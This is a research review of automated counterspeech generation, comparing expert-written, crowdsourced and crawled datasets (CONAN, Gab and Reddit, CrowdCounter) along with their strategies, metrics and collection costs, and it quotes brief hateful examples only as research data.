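# Automated Counterspeech Generation: Scarce Data, Scale and Generalisation

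## What counterspeech is and what models learn it from

Counterspeech is a non-aggressive reply that challenges hate speech while the hateful post stays up. Social media companies mostly delete posts and suspend accounts instead, which draws complaints of censorship and often just moves the users to another site. Some non-governmental organisations (NGOs) therefore train staff and volunteers, known as NGO operators, to write replies by hand, but the operators cannot keep up with the volume of hate speech. Since about 2019, researchers have tried to help them with language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word and can therefore write. These models learn counterspeech from examples, but good ones are scarce because few people are trained to write them.

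### Hate speech, targets and pairs

Definitions of hate speech vary in breadth. *CONAN* (Chung, Kuzmenko and colleagues, 2019) cites a UNESCO definition that covers speech advocating incitement to harm against people identified with a social or demographic group. *A Benchmark Dataset for Learning to Intervene in Online Hate Speech* (Qian, Bethke and colleagues, 2019) gave its paid writers Facebook's definition, which covers any direct attack on people based on a protected characteristic such as race, religion, sex, caste or disability. *CrowdCounter* (Saha, Datta and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes hate speech from offensive speech, meaning profane or very rude insults, but includes replies to both. A "hate speech" dataset may therefore contain anything from calls for violence to crude insults. The target of a hateful text is the group it attacks, such as Muslims, women or migrants.

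The usual unit of data is a pair consisting of one hateful text and one reply. In a pair from CONAN, the hateful text is "Every Muslim is a potential terrorist." The NGO operator answered that every Muslim is also a potential peacemaker, doctor or philanthropist, and asked what the author's point was. Three people's replies to the same text count as three pairs.

Researchers also disagree about which replies count as counterspeech. Benesch, Ruths and colleagues, in *Considerations for Successful Counterspeech*, a guide that grew out of a study of Twitter, include any direct response to hateful or dangerous speech. According to *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (Bonaldi, Chung and colleagues, 2024), the most common definition among researchers who build language software is narrower and requires the reply to be non-aggressive and to offer evidence, arguments or another viewpoint. Many of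 these researchers call it "counter-narrative".

### Strategies

Susan Benesch and her colleagues first sorted replies on Twitter into eight strategies. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023) lists them as facts, hypocrisy, consequences, affiliation, denouncing, humour, tone and the use of media such as images. *Thou Shalt Not Hate* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2018) dropped images from Benesch's list and split tone into positive and hostile, because a kind reply is more likely than an insult to calm an exchange. The CONAN team added counter-questions after noticing how often NGO operators asked them.

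The examples below answer the claim that immigrants are stealing a country's resources. Where Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues give an example, the one below paraphrases it. The counts come from the 6,898 YouTube comments that Mathew and colleagues identified as counterspeech, and one comment can have several labels.

| Strategy | What the reply does | YouTube comments |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Corrects a false claim: migrants pay in more than they take out | 752 |
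| Hypocrisy or contradiction | Turns the claim on its author: Britain took plenty from its colonies | 1,038 |
| Consequences | Warns of harm or punishment: posting this is illegal | 728 |
| Affiliation | Finds common ground: I'm British too and I know times are hard | 565 |
| Denouncing | Calls the message unacceptable without arguing against it | 1,331 |
| Humour | Jokes: remember this on your next Spanish holiday | 1,100 |
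| Positive tone | Answers warmly: immigrants keep the health service running | 864 |
| Hostile tone | Swears at or insults the author | 2,741 |
| Counter-questions | Asks for reasons: all immigrants, or only those from poorer countries? | not counted |
| Images | Replies with a photograph, meme or video | not counted |

Hostile replies make up about 40 per cent of the YouTube comments. They are not counterspeech under the non-aggressive definition, and a model trained on them would learn to insult people.

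Research teams disagree about whether counterspeech should use facts. CONAN's operators follow guidelines that call for credible evidence, but Benesch and colleagues discourage fact-checking. They argue that people with entrenched views tend to fit new facts to the conclusion they already hold. Saha and colleagues cited that advice when they left facts out of the six types of counterspeech they asked for. The evidence for the advice is thin, because Benesch and colleagues watched spontaneous exchanges on one platform and looked mainly for apologies and deleted tweets from the original author. They allow that a correction may still help bystanders.

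### The task, and two ways to get a model to do it

Qian and colleagues set out the generation task: given a conversation that contains hate speech, write a reply that could hold it back. Later researchers have mostly shortened the conversation to a single hateful text. Training adjusts the model to maximise

$$\sum_{(c,r)\in D}\log p(r\mid c)$$

where $D$ is the collection, $c$ a conversation, $r$ a reply that a person wrote to it, and $p(r\mid c)$ the probability that the model assigns to that reply. The model writes one word at a time, so $p(r\mid c)$ is a product of next-word probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Nothing in this objective rewards persuasion, or even truth. Training pulls the model towards whatever the people in $D$ happened to write, which is why it matters so much who they were.

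Fine-tuning applies this objective to a model that already has a general command of the language. In *Generating Counter Narratives against Online Hate Speech*, Tekiroğlu, Chung and Guerini (2020) fine-tuned GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 345 million adjustable parameters, originally trained on 8 million web pages. They used 5,366 pairs of hateful texts and replies, and marked the start and end of each text and reply. When they then fed in a new hateful text, the model continued the pattern by generating a reply.

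Prompting does not change the model's parameters. In zero-shot prompting, the user gives a general-purpose model only an instruction and the hateful text. In few-shot prompting, the user adds a few example pairs for the model to imitate. Bonaldi and colleagues preferred few-shot prompting in their 2024 survey, and warned that models without specific instructions default to general strategies such as denouncing. A handful of pairs can be enough for a prompt, whereas fine-tuning benefits from thousands. Prompting therefore reduces the need for data, but people still have to write the examples and the test material.

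### Where pairs come from

The cheapest way to get counterspeech is to crawl the internet for replies that users have already posted. Mathew and colleagues searched YouTube for phrases such as "I hate Jews", chose hateful videos by hand, and found that 49.5 per cent of the direct comments were counterspeech. Few crawls find such a high proportion. *Just Collect, Don't Filter* (Möhle, Orlikowski and Cimiano, 2023), which gathered German tweets, describes counterspeech on social media as rare, and one collection of 20,000 tweets in Bonaldi and colleagues' survey contains 116 examples. Crawled datasets also shrink over time, because researchers often distribute only the identifiers of tweets, and deleted tweets can no longer be retrieved. The CONAN team reports that one Twitter collection had lost over 60 per cent of its pairs.

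The alternative is to have people write replies for the dataset. They can be many paid workers with brief instructions (crowdsourcing) or a small group of trained experts (nichesourcing), such as the NGO operators who wrote CONAN.

A model can do part of the writing by drafting pairs, which people then accept, correct (known as post-editing) or discard. In *Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection*, Fanton, Bonaldi and colleagues (2021) retrained the model on the corrected pairs and repeated the cycle. Bonaldi and colleagues advise against relying on fully automatic collection alone, given how sensitive the material is.

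### Three demands on a dataset

Tekiroğlu and colleagues judge a collection by its quantity and quality, and they divide quality into conformity and diversity. Conformity means that the replies follow NGO guidelines, which are to avoid abuse, cite credible sources, consider the reply's effect and use sarcasm cautiously. Diversity means that the replies vary in both argument and wording. Replies can differ in wording but make the same argument, as with "Any source?" and "Do you have a link?", which share no words but both ask for evidence. Diversity matters in practice because an operator who keeps posting the same sentence loses credibility.

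To compare collections, the team sampled 100 pairs from one dataset of each kind and labelled the replies by strategy. The last row gives each dataset's repetition rate, which measures how often word sequences recur. A lower rate means more varied wording.

| Replies per 100 | Crawled | Crowdsourced | Expert-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Denouncing only | 16 | 76 | 10 |
| Denouncing plus another strategy | 0 | 10 | 9 |
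| Other strategies | 34 | 14 | 81 |
| Repetition rate | 3.16 | 4.83 | 2.72 |

The crawled replies fail on conformity, and the crowdsourced replies fail on diversity. The experts' replies do well on both, but there are few of them. About 100 operators wrote roughly 4,000 pairs, while more than 900 crowdworkers wrote about 41,000 replies. That is around 40 per operator and 45 per crowdworker, so expert replies are scarce because there are few operators.

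The gap between 76 and 10 probably overstates the experts' advantage somewhat, because the two groups answered different kinds of hateful text. Qian and colleagues found their posts by searching for hate keywords, so the crowdworkers often had little more than a slur to answer. The operators mostly answered short texts that NGO trainers had written to cover the typical arguments against Islam, which gave them arguments to rebut. Saha and colleagues removed slur-heavy posts from their own material because a stock denunciation answers them easily.

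### Measuring repetition and novelty

The repetition rate comes from machine translation. Cettolo, Bertoldi and Federico (2014), in *The Repetition Rate of Text as a Predictor of the Effectiveness*, define it as

$$RR=\left(\prod_{n=1}^{4}\frac{\sum_S\left[V(n)-V(n,1)\right]}{\sum_S V(n)}\right)^{1/4}$$

$S$ is a 1,000-word window that slides along the text, which makes collections of different sizes comparable. $V(n)$ is the number of distinct $n$-word sequences in the window, and $V(n,1)$ is the number of those that occur exactly once. Each fraction is the share of distinct sequences that occur more than once, and the formula takes the geometric mean of these shares for sequences of one to four words.

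Take three replies as a toy collection: "Please do not use that word", "Please do not use that slur" and "Do you have a source?" They fit in one window. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, and counting only sequences inside a single reply, gives:

| Sequence length | Distinct sequences | Occurring more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 11 | 5 | 0.455 |
| 2 words | 10 | 4 | 0.400 |
| 3 words | 8 | 3 | 0.375 |
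| 4 words | 6 | 2 | 0.333 |

The four shares multiply to 0.0227, and the fourth root of that is 0.39. If the second reply were "Which group do you mean?", no four-word sequence would recur, so one share would be zero and the whole rate would drop to 0, even though "do you" still appears twice. This matters for very small sets but hardly at all for windows of 1,000 words. The rate runs from 0 to 1, and counterspeech researchers evidently multiply it by 100, so their 2.72 corresponds to 0.0272.

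Novelty compares new texts with the training texts. Wang and Wan (2018), in *SentiGAN*, a paper on generating reviews, used it to check whether a model was simply copying. The formula, as it appears in *CounterGeDi* (2022), a paper on controlling the tone of counterspeech, is

$$\text{novelty}(s)=\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_i\left(1-\max_j\psi(s_i,c_j)\right)$$

Here $s$ is the set of new replies, $c$ is the training set, and $\psi$ is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both combined. The score compares each new reply only with the most similar text in the training set. Comparing each new reply with the other new replies instead gives a corresponding score for diversity.

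Suppose a model trained on the three toy replies produces two new ones. "Please do not use that language" shares five words with the closest training reply, and the two replies contain seven distinct words in total, so its novelty is 1 − 5/7 = 0.29. "Can you link a study?" shares two of eight distinct words with "Do you have a source?", so its novelty is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. The average novelty is 0.52.

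On real data the measure does detect copying. A network that Tekiroğlu and colleagues trained from scratch on expert-written pairs scored 0.10, while GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same pairs scored 0.70. The copying network still scored higher on overlap with reference answers.

The toy example also shows that word overlap can miss shared meaning, since "Can you link a study?" earns the high score despite making the same request as "Do you have a source?" The problem is worse in longer texts. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) demonstrates that as texts get longer, the overlap in word sequences falls towards zero even for paraphrases, while a comparison of meanings still detects the similarity. Some counterspeech researchers now report meaning-based scores as well, for example in *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias* (2025). Researchers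 also still use word overlap to measure diversity, as in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026). Neither score measures quality, since gibberish would be highly novel.

### What generalisation means here

A model generalises if it writes sound replies to hateful texts unlike those in its training pairs. The texts may differ in target, platform or language.

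For targets, researchers can remove one group from the training data and test the model on it alone; that group is the held-out target. Swapping one group's name for another's will not do, because the accusations differ and so do people's answers. In Mathew and colleagues' comments, warnings of consequences make up 15 per cent of the strategy labels under videos attacking Black people and 4 per cent under videos attacking Jews. (That is what commenters chose to write, which need not be what works.)

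Posts differ in length and style across platforms. In Qian and colleagues' data, the average Reddit comment has 58 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the average post on Gab, a network with many users banned from Twitter, has 36. The texts that NGO trainers write differ even more from ordinary posts. Saha and colleagues say that a system built on such invented hate speech cannot work on real platforms, but this claim still needs testing.

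Of the 20 collections in Bonaldi and colleagues' survey, 15 are in English only, and the other five add only French, Italian and Spanish. Translation can supply the words in other languages, but the same Spanish word can be a slur in one country and harmless in another. Stereotypes about a group also depend on a place's history, so a faithful translation may answer an accusation that nobody makes there.

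## CONAN: responses written by trained NGO staff

Chung and colleagues collected CONAN's expert-written counterspeech with three organisations: Stop Hate UK, the Collectif Contre l'Islamophobie en France and the Italian section of Amnesty International. The dataset's hateful texts, in English, French and Italian, all attack Muslims or Islam.

### Nine sessions of three hours

For each language, two NGO trainers wrote about 50 short hateful texts that covered the usual arguments against Islam. The research team put these texts into an online form, where operators anonymously entered their age, gender and education, then wrote up to five replies to each text. A second form let them write and answer a hateful text of their own. The operators already knew their NGO's guidelines, so the main new instruction was to follow their intuition and not overthink, because the team wanted many varied replies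 more than a few perfect ones.

Each NGO held three sessions on different days, usually with around 20 operators sitting at computers in the same room. A session lasted about three hours. The team chose that length after a pilot, in which operators tired and stopped producing useful replies after three hours. At least 111 operators took part in the nine sessions, and they produced 4,078 pairs at an average of about eight minutes a reply:

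$$4{,}078 \times 8\ \text{minutes} \approx 544\ \text{hours}$$

Nine three-hour sessions with 20 people each come to 540 hours, almost the same figure, so the eight minutes are probably the total session time, including pauses, divided by the number of replies. Chung, Tekiroğlu and colleagues (2021), in *Empowering NGOs in Countering Online Hate Messages*, calculated it that way when they went back to the same NGOs, and again got eight minutes. The time covers looking up information and working out an argument as well as typing.

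A collection of 40,000 pairs, about the size of the crowdsourced one, would take 5,333 hours at this rate. Not counting the 4,078 pairs already collected, that is another 89 sessions of 20 people, or 16 sessions for each of the 111 operators. A well-funded project could pay for that many hours, which is about three years of full-time work for one person. But nobody can do this work full time if they stop being useful after three hours, and most operators are volunteers with other things to do.

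Eight minutes is probably less than a reply normally takes. The operators had been told not to overthink, and they were given the hateful texts. On a real platform they would also have to find posts worth answering. One of the ten experienced counterspeakers interviewed for *Counterspeakers' Perspectives* (Mun, Buerger and colleagues, 2024) spent up to two hours on that search.

Later projects have not found a faster way to write pairs by hand. Fanton and colleagues asked 20 experts from two NGOs to repeat CONAN's procedure with more targets for a new collection. The experts wrote 880 pairs in about a month, or 44 each, compared with 37 per operator in CONAN. Bonaldi, Martone and Guerini (2026), in *CATCH-ME if you RAG*, worked for 18 months with 12 NGO operators and 11 fact-checkers, who produced invented dialogues between a hateful user and a counterspeaker. When these experts wrote a dialogue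 entirely by hand, each message took about 235 seconds, so a hateful message and its reply took 7.9 minutes, about as much expert time as a pair took in CONAN seven years earlier. The comparison is inexact because the CATCH-ME experts wrote both sides but had the supporting documents to hand.

### 4,078 pairs, 248 hateful texts

The number of pairs makes CONAN look broader than it is, because many replies answer the same text.

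| | English | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 1,288 | 1,719 | 1,071 |
| Different hateful texts | 136 | 50 | 62 |
| Average replies per text | 9.5 | 34.4 | 17.3 |
| Standard deviation of replies per text | 7.6 | 53.9 | 26.5 |
| Total words in the hateful texts | 2,950 | 434 | 751 |

French has the most pairs but the fewest hateful texts, with 50 texts totalling 434 words. The replies are also unevenly spread. In French and Italian, the standard deviation of replies per text is larger than the average. Since no text can have fewer than zero replies, a few texts must have received a great many while most received few. Operators who worked down a list and ran out of time would produce this pattern, though that is only a guess.

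The topics of the hateful texts also differ a lot between languages, although Chung and colleagues, who labelled them, describe the topics as fairly evenly distributed. In English, 15 per cent of the topic labels are for accusations of rape and 10 per cent for other crimes. In French, both figures are zero, while a quarter of the labels are for the claim that Muslims oppress women. In Italian, 36 per cent are for "Islamisation", the idea that Muslims are taking over. A model trained only on the French pairs would have well over a thousand replies to learn from, but none that answer a claim about crime.

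Many replies to the same hateful text show a model that a claim can have several good answers, but they don't show it how to answer claims missing from the dataset. At CONAN's average of 16 replies per text, even 40,000 pairs would cover only about 2,400 hateful texts.

### How 4,078 pairs became 15,000

The team then enlarged the collection without asking the operators for anything more. They hired three people with no special training in counterspeech, who spent about 200 hours on paraphrasing, translating and labelling. NGO trainers checked the results.

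The three wrote two paraphrases of every hateful text, 496 in all. Pairing each paraphrase with every reply to the original text gave 8,156 new pairs, and translating the original French and Italian pairs into English added another 2,790. Including the original pairs, the total came to 15,024.

*Counter-narratives datasets to fight hate speech*, Guerini's online repository for the data, now lists 14,988 pairs, because the team later removed nine original pairs that fell below their standard, along with their copies, for a total of 36. An English original has two copies, both with paraphrased hateful texts, while a French or Italian one has a third copy in English translation. All nine must therefore have been French or Italian, and each poor reply had counted as four pairs.

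Paraphrasing and translation added no arguments that the operators had not already made, but both can still help a model. The paraphrases raised the number of different words in the English hateful texts from 947 to 1,631, so a model can learn from more ways of making the same accusation. Translation raised the number of replies available in English from 1,288 to 4,078, though some don't suit arguments about other countries. For example, one French operator defends the veil by appealing to *laïcité*, the French form of secularism, which is of little use in an argument about Britain.

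A reply may also fit a paraphrase less well than it fits the original text. To check this, the team showed three annotators 120 pairs and asked whether the reply was clearly tied to the hateful text.

| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Judged clearly tied |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 85% |
| Paraphrased hateful text, original reply | 50 | 74% |
| Hateful text with a reply to a different text | 50 | 4% |

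The low figure for mismatched pairs is reassuring because it means that most of CONAN's replies address a particular accusation and would look out of place under another. The paraphrased pairs scored much closer to the originals than to the mismatched pairs, so paraphrasing preserved most of the fit. The size of the loss is less certain, because 20 original pairs are too few to measure an 11-point gap precisely.

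Copies cause more trouble when researchers divide the data into training and test sets. Tekiroğlu and colleagues trained on the originals, the translations and one set of paraphrases, and tested on the other set of paraphrases. Every correct answer in the test was therefore also in the training data, so a model could score well by copying replies from it. The network that mostly did so scored 0.57 on BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences a text shares with a reference answer. GPT-2, which wrote much more original replies, scored 0.32. Tekiroğlu and colleagues point out the overlap and warn against comparing the scores directly. Splitting CONAN at random will create the same problem unless all copies of a reply stay in the same set.

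### What the operators wrote

Two annotators per language labelled every reply by strategy. More than half the replies received two labels, so the figures below are percentages of all labels.

| Strategy | English | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 38 | 37 | 47 |
| Denouncing | 19 | 18 | 13 |
| Hypocrisy or contradiction | 16 | 14 | 10 |
| Counter-questions | 12 | 11 | 16 |
| Humour | 8 | 6 | 5 |
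| Positive tone | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Affiliation | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Consequences | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hostile tone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The mix is similar in all three countries, as expected from NGOs with similar guidelines. Operators argued with the claim far more often than they simply condemned it, and none of their replies was labelled hostile, unlike many replies that researchers crawl from social media. The operators also hardly ever warned of consequences or looked for common ground with the author, so a model trained on CONAN will learn little about either.

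The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the annotators agreed only moderately on strategy before they discussed their disagreements. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A reply such as "Can you bring in data in support of your statement?" is easy to label, but many replies mix a fact with a question or a joke.

Chung and colleagues also tested whether a writer's gender affects how readers receive a reply. They took 230 pairs written by four men and four women in the same age range and asked annotators whether they would definitely use each reply. The annotators said yes to 47 per cent of the replies by writers of their own gender and 32 per cent of the others. The team concluded that gender influences the writing even when everyone follows the same guidelines.

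That may be right, but eight writers and three annotators are very few. One popular writer or one hard-to-please annotator could explain much of the gap, and the team's significance test doesn't allow for this. Still, the result is a reason to look at who volunteered. University graduates wrote 95 per cent of the English replies, and people aged 21 to 30 wrote 74 per cent. Men wrote 61 per cent of the French replies, and people in their thirties wrote about half. If readers prefer replies from people like themselves, a model trained on CONAN will suit some users better than others.

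### Why so few people can do this work

A research team first needs an NGO that is willing to help. The 2024 survey by Bonaldi and colleagues rates expert writing as the best source of counterspeech and also the most expensive, and Tekiroğlu and colleagues add that agreements with specialised NGOs are hard to reach. Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 74 studies for *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?* and found that researchers use expert writing less than any other source of counterspeech. They name lack of money and contacts as the main barriers. One team they reviewed used crowdworkers for "lack of direct access to expert NGO operators". The review also found that some papers use "expert" for computer scientists or linguists, who may never have answered a hateful post, so counting all data labelled "expert" would overstate the supply.

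The targets a dataset covers also depend on which NGOs the researchers know. CONAN's partners were working against Islamophobia, so the dataset covers hate speech against Muslims. Dinkar and colleagues chose to study online abuse of women because the NGOs they knew worked on it. A researcher who wants replies to hate speech against Roma or disabled people has to find an organisation that does that work and has operators available.

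The operators face some danger. According to the 2021 follow-up by Chung and colleagues, they mostly use fake profiles when they answer hate speech online. Several of the people whom Mun and colleagues interviewed described attacks that followed their replies, and the risk is greater for those who live under authoritarian governments or in conflict zones. Mun and colleagues also surveyed ordinary social media users, nearly all American. Of the 330 who had seen hate speech online, 73 per cent had at some time stayed silent because a reply seemed pointless, 31 per cent because they feared anger or threats, 22 per cent because they did not know what to say and 21 per cent because they lacked the time. Training can help people who do not know what to say but does much less for the others, which is one reason an NGO cannot simply train more volunteers until it has enough.

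Writing for a dataset removes the risk of retaliation, since nobody posts the replies, but the writers still have to read abuse for hours. Later projects therefore set limits. Fanton and colleagues told the people who corrected their model's drafts to work no more than two or three hours a day, and met them every week to check for signs of distress. The CATCH-ME team spread the work over 18 months and met every two weeks. They report no major problems, and suggest that their experts' long experience of such material helped. The follow-up to CONAN cites evidence of lasting psychological harm among content moderators exposed to extreme material, but the risk may well be lower for someone who answers short texts for an afternoon. The limits are still sensible, though they slow collection further.

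### Why the hateful texts are invented

CONAN's team chose not to collect the replies that operators were already posting online, because publishing them could have led hateful users to the operators' accounts. The dataset would also have shrunk over time, as crawled datasets do. Asking trainers to write the texts also let the team make sure that all the common arguments against Islam were included, some of which a keyword search might miss.

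The CATCH-ME team made the same choice in 2026, adding that invented dialogues protect the privacy of the other people in a conversation and let experts concentrate on the replies. These are good reasons, and any researcher would find it hard to ignore the one about safety.

The hate speech texts in CONAN are simpler than most real posts. They average 22 words in English, 12 in Italian and 9 in French, and nearly all make a single accusation. The annotators who sorted them by topic reached a kappa of 0.92, almost perfect agreement, which Chung and colleagues attribute to how short and typical the texts are. Real hate speech is often indirect or ambiguous, as Bonaldi and colleagues acknowledge in CATCH-ME, so a responder has to work out what the writer means before answering. CONAN does not train a model to do this, although Chung and colleagues did try its replies on a small sample of real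 tweets.

Invented texts also have no author, date or audience. Dinkar and colleagues showed real posts to groups from five NGOs that work on violence against women. Before discussing a reply, participants asked how old a post was, because answering an old one can bring it new attention, and how many followers its author had. Participants from two of the NGOs, one of them represented by young activists who had survived such violence, favoured sarcasm or shaming against someone with a large following, but a gentler tone with a young person who might be drifting towards extremism. Both people could write the same post. CONAN's operators saw only the text, so a model cannot learn from its pairs to tell these cases apart.

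## Gab, Reddit and CrowdCounter: responses written by crowdworkers

Qian and colleagues avoided CONAN's shortage of writers and its invented hate speech by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to answer real conversations. They collected ten times as many replies as the NGO operators had written, but most of the workers' replies seem to do little more than tell a user off for a bad word. Five years later, Saha and colleagues changed the task to get better writing from the same kind of workers. Their results help show how much of the problem came from the workers' inexperience and how much from the task.

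### Real conversations, found by keyword

Qian's team took its Reddit forums from a list in the magazine *Vice* of the "whiniest most low-key toxic" ones. Reddit had already removed three, which left ten, including r/The_Donald, r/MensRights and r/KotakuInAction. The team took the 200 most popular submissions from each forum, searched the comments for hate keywords and rebuilt the conversation around every match. They searched all Gab posts from October 2018 in the same way. To spare the workers, they dropped conversations of more than 20 comments.

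Each job contained five conversations. A worker first marked the posts that were hate speech under Facebook's definition, then wrote a reply of up to 140 characters that could "probably hold it back". The instructions ruled out general replies such as "Please do not say that" and gave examples of replies the team would reject. Unlike CONAN's operators, the workers could see the posts before and after the hateful one.

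Three workers handled each conversation. A post counted as hate speech if at least two of them marked it, and the team kept a reply only if its writer had agreed with the majority.

| | Reddit | Gab |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 5,020 | 11,825 |
| Conversations with hate speech | 3,847 (77%) | 11,169 (94%) |
| Posts marked as hate speech | 5,257 | 14,614 |
| Replies | 10,243 | 31,487 |
| Different replies | 7,641 | 21,747 |
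| Average length of a reply in tokens | 18.0 | 17.3 |

The 15,016 conversations with hate speech cover a much wider range of hateful content than CONAN's 248 hateful texts. But three in ten of the 41,730 replies repeat another reply word for word, which Tekiroğlu and colleagues attribute to workers using the same answer for similar posts.

### Why the replies sound like a moderator

Qian and colleagues noticed that the workers often named the offensive word and asked the user to stop using it, or classified the post as racist, sexist or homophobic. Some expressed sympathy ("I understand your frustration") before objecting. Others suggested that the user do something, such as read up on how a country allocates its resources. All of these except the suggestions are ways of denouncing.

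One conversation was about a schoolboy punished for supporting the British party UKIP. One user attacked left-wing teachers with a slur for disabled people, and another wrote that Jews "infest everything". Of the three workers who replied, two said such language was unacceptable and the third recommended some research on the Holocaust. None of them addressed the complaint about teachers, which was the conversation's main subject.

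The task probably encouraged this. Workers had just decided which posts broke Facebook's rules, and the easiest reply was to announce that decision. Many replies sound like they came from moderators, and one tells the user that a homophobic slur "is not permitted here". Workers could also easily get round the ban on general replies by naming the slur in a stock sentence.

The posts often left crowdworkers little to say beyond objecting to the word used. Insults about disability are the most common kind in the data, and people often use them against anyone they dislike, as with the teachers. Such a post contains no claim about disabled people that a reply could refute, so an NGO operator might well have objected to the word too.

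### What models learned from the crowd

Qian and colleagues trained three neural networks on the replies, all much simpler than GPT-2. A sequence-to-sequence model read the conversation and wrote a reply word by word. A variational autoencoder added random variation at an intermediate step, which ought to make replies more varied. The third model used reinforcement learning, in which a model adjusts itself to earn a higher reward. Its reward for a reply $r$ to a conversation $c$ was

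$$rw(c,r)=\lambda_1\log p(r\mid c)+\lambda_2\log p_{back}(c\mid r)$$

Here $p_{back}(c\mid r)$ is the probability that another network assigns to the conversation given only the reply, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. A stock reply could answer almost any conversation, so it does little to help predict this one, and its $p_{back}$ is low.

Mechanical Turk workers then compared the models on 450 conversations. They chose the reply most likely to reduce hate speech, and after every ten conversations they chose the model with the most varied replies. The figures are percentages of their answers.

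| | Most effective: Gab | Most effective: Reddit | Most varied: Gab | Most varied: Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 41.6 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| Sequence-to-sequence | 22.4 | 31.1 | 28.0 | 34.0 |
| Variational autoencoder | 20.0 | 26.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Tie | 16.0 | 12.9 | 26.0 | 32.0 |

The extra reward helped on Gab but not on Reddit, where the models had less than a third as much training data. The autoencoder, which was designed to produce varied replies, gave much the same sentences about disability slurs to a large part of the Gab test set. In one case it generated an objection to the "r-word" in reply to a racist post that did not contain it. When the judges could also choose a reply written by a person, they preferred it at least 70 per cent of the time.

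The team also tried giving every Gab conversation the same reply, "Please do not use derogatory language." It scored 18.2 on METEOR, which measures how well the words of a reply match those of reference replies, while the sequence-to-sequence model scored 23.6. One fixed sentence can only come that close to the model's score if the workers' replies are very similar to each other.

A better model does not fix the repetitiveness of crowdsourced training data. Tekiroğlu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on 26,320 crowdsourced pairs and another on 5,366 expert-written pairs. The first copy had nearly five times as much data, but its output was more repetitive (a repetition rate of 5.89 against 3.23) and less novel (0.46 against 0.70). Both copies had repetition rates about 20 per cent higher than their training data.

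### What a sample of 100 pairs can show

The best-known evidence that crowdworkers mostly denounce comes from Tekiroğlu and colleagues, who compared 100 pairs from each kind of collection. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent intervals for the percentage in the whole collection, calculated for this report with the standard formula.

| Replies per 100 | Crawled | Crowdsourced | Expert-written |
|---|---|---|---|
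| Hostile | 50 (40–60) | 0 (0–4) | 0 (0–4) |
| Denouncing only | 16 (10–24) | 76 (67–83) | 10 (6–17) |

A sample of 100 pairs is enough to establish a gap as large as 76 against 10, but it is less reliable for ruling out something rare. If 4 per cent of the crowdworkers' replies were hostile, the full collection would have well over 1,500 hostile replies, and a sample of 100 could still contain none of them.

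The labelling is a bigger source of doubt than the sample size. Mathew, Kumar and colleagues (2018) collected the crawled replies for *Analyzing the hate and counter speech accounts on Twitter*. They searched for tweets such as "I hate Muslims", found 1,290 replies that opposed them, and labelled 357 of these (28 per cent) as hostile. A random sample of 100 should then contain about 19 to 37 hostile replies, not 50. Perhaps Tekiroğlu's team defined hostility more broadly, or perhaps the tweets still online by then were not typical of the original set. Either way, the share of replies given a label can evidently differ by some 20 points between two teams. Even with a shift of that size, the crowd would still denounce about five times as often as the operators.

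The team calculated the repetition rates from the whole collections rather than from this sample. The rates were 3.16 for the crawled replies, 4.83 for the crowdsourced ones and 2.72 for the experts'. Because the team removed exact duplicates first, 4.83 understates how often a reader of the crowdsourced data would see the same sentence.

Even a larger sample could not show how well crowdworkers would do with a better task or with the kind of posts the operators answered.

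### CrowdCounter's tests and rules

Saha and colleagues started from HateXplain, a collection of labelled posts from Twitter and Gab. They kept only the Gab posts, because Twitter had restricted the sharing of its data, and left out any post that two or more annotators had considered normal. They also removed posts with fewer than ten non-slur words. They then picked 1,325 posts at random from the 7,474 that remained. The posts attack ten groups, most often Black people, Muslims, Jews and women, so CrowdCounter covers many more targets than CONAN.

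Workers had to pass a pilot test to take part. They answered ten hateful texts from older datasets, and a researcher with over five years' experience of writing counterspeech checked the answers. Of the 194 workers, 91 passed by writing at least eight good replies. Eight of the ten texts were attacks on Muslims, mostly short and clear like those in CONAN, so the test may not have shown how well a worker could handle a messy Gab post.

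Only 44 of the 91 went on to write for the dataset. Three workers answered each post, and each had to use a different strategy from a list of six: warning of consequences, asking a question, denouncing (which the team calls shaming), pointing out a contradiction, showing empathy or making a joke. They could add other strategies but could not write hostile replies. Facts were not on the list, though workers could include them.

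The website then ran three automatic checks and made the worker rewrite any reply that failed:

- The reply had to be longer than five words.
- It had to pass a grammar checker.
- It could not be too similar to a reply that had already appeared more than ten times.

For the similarity check, a language model turned each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The website rejected a new reply if its similarity to a frequent one exceeded 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. This prevents unlimited reuse of one sentence, but a phrase can appear ten times before the check applies, and a looser paraphrase can still pass after that. The researcher also read three samples from each batch of 50 posts, or about 80 in all.

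The result was 3,435 replies (3,425 according to the abstract). That is 78 per worker, compared with 45 in Qian's collection.

### Better scores, with some copying from the examples

Saha and colleagues compared their replies with samples of the same size from the Gab and Reddit collections. They measured diversity as one minus the average similarity in meaning between two replies. For argument, counter-argument, counterspeech and toxicity, they used classifiers, which are models trained to recognise a type of text. Each score is the classifier's average confidence that a reply belongs to that type.

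| | Gab | Reddit | CrowdCounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 15.5 | 16.0 | 20.7 |
| Diversity | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Argument | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Counter-argument | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Counterspeech | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Toxicity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
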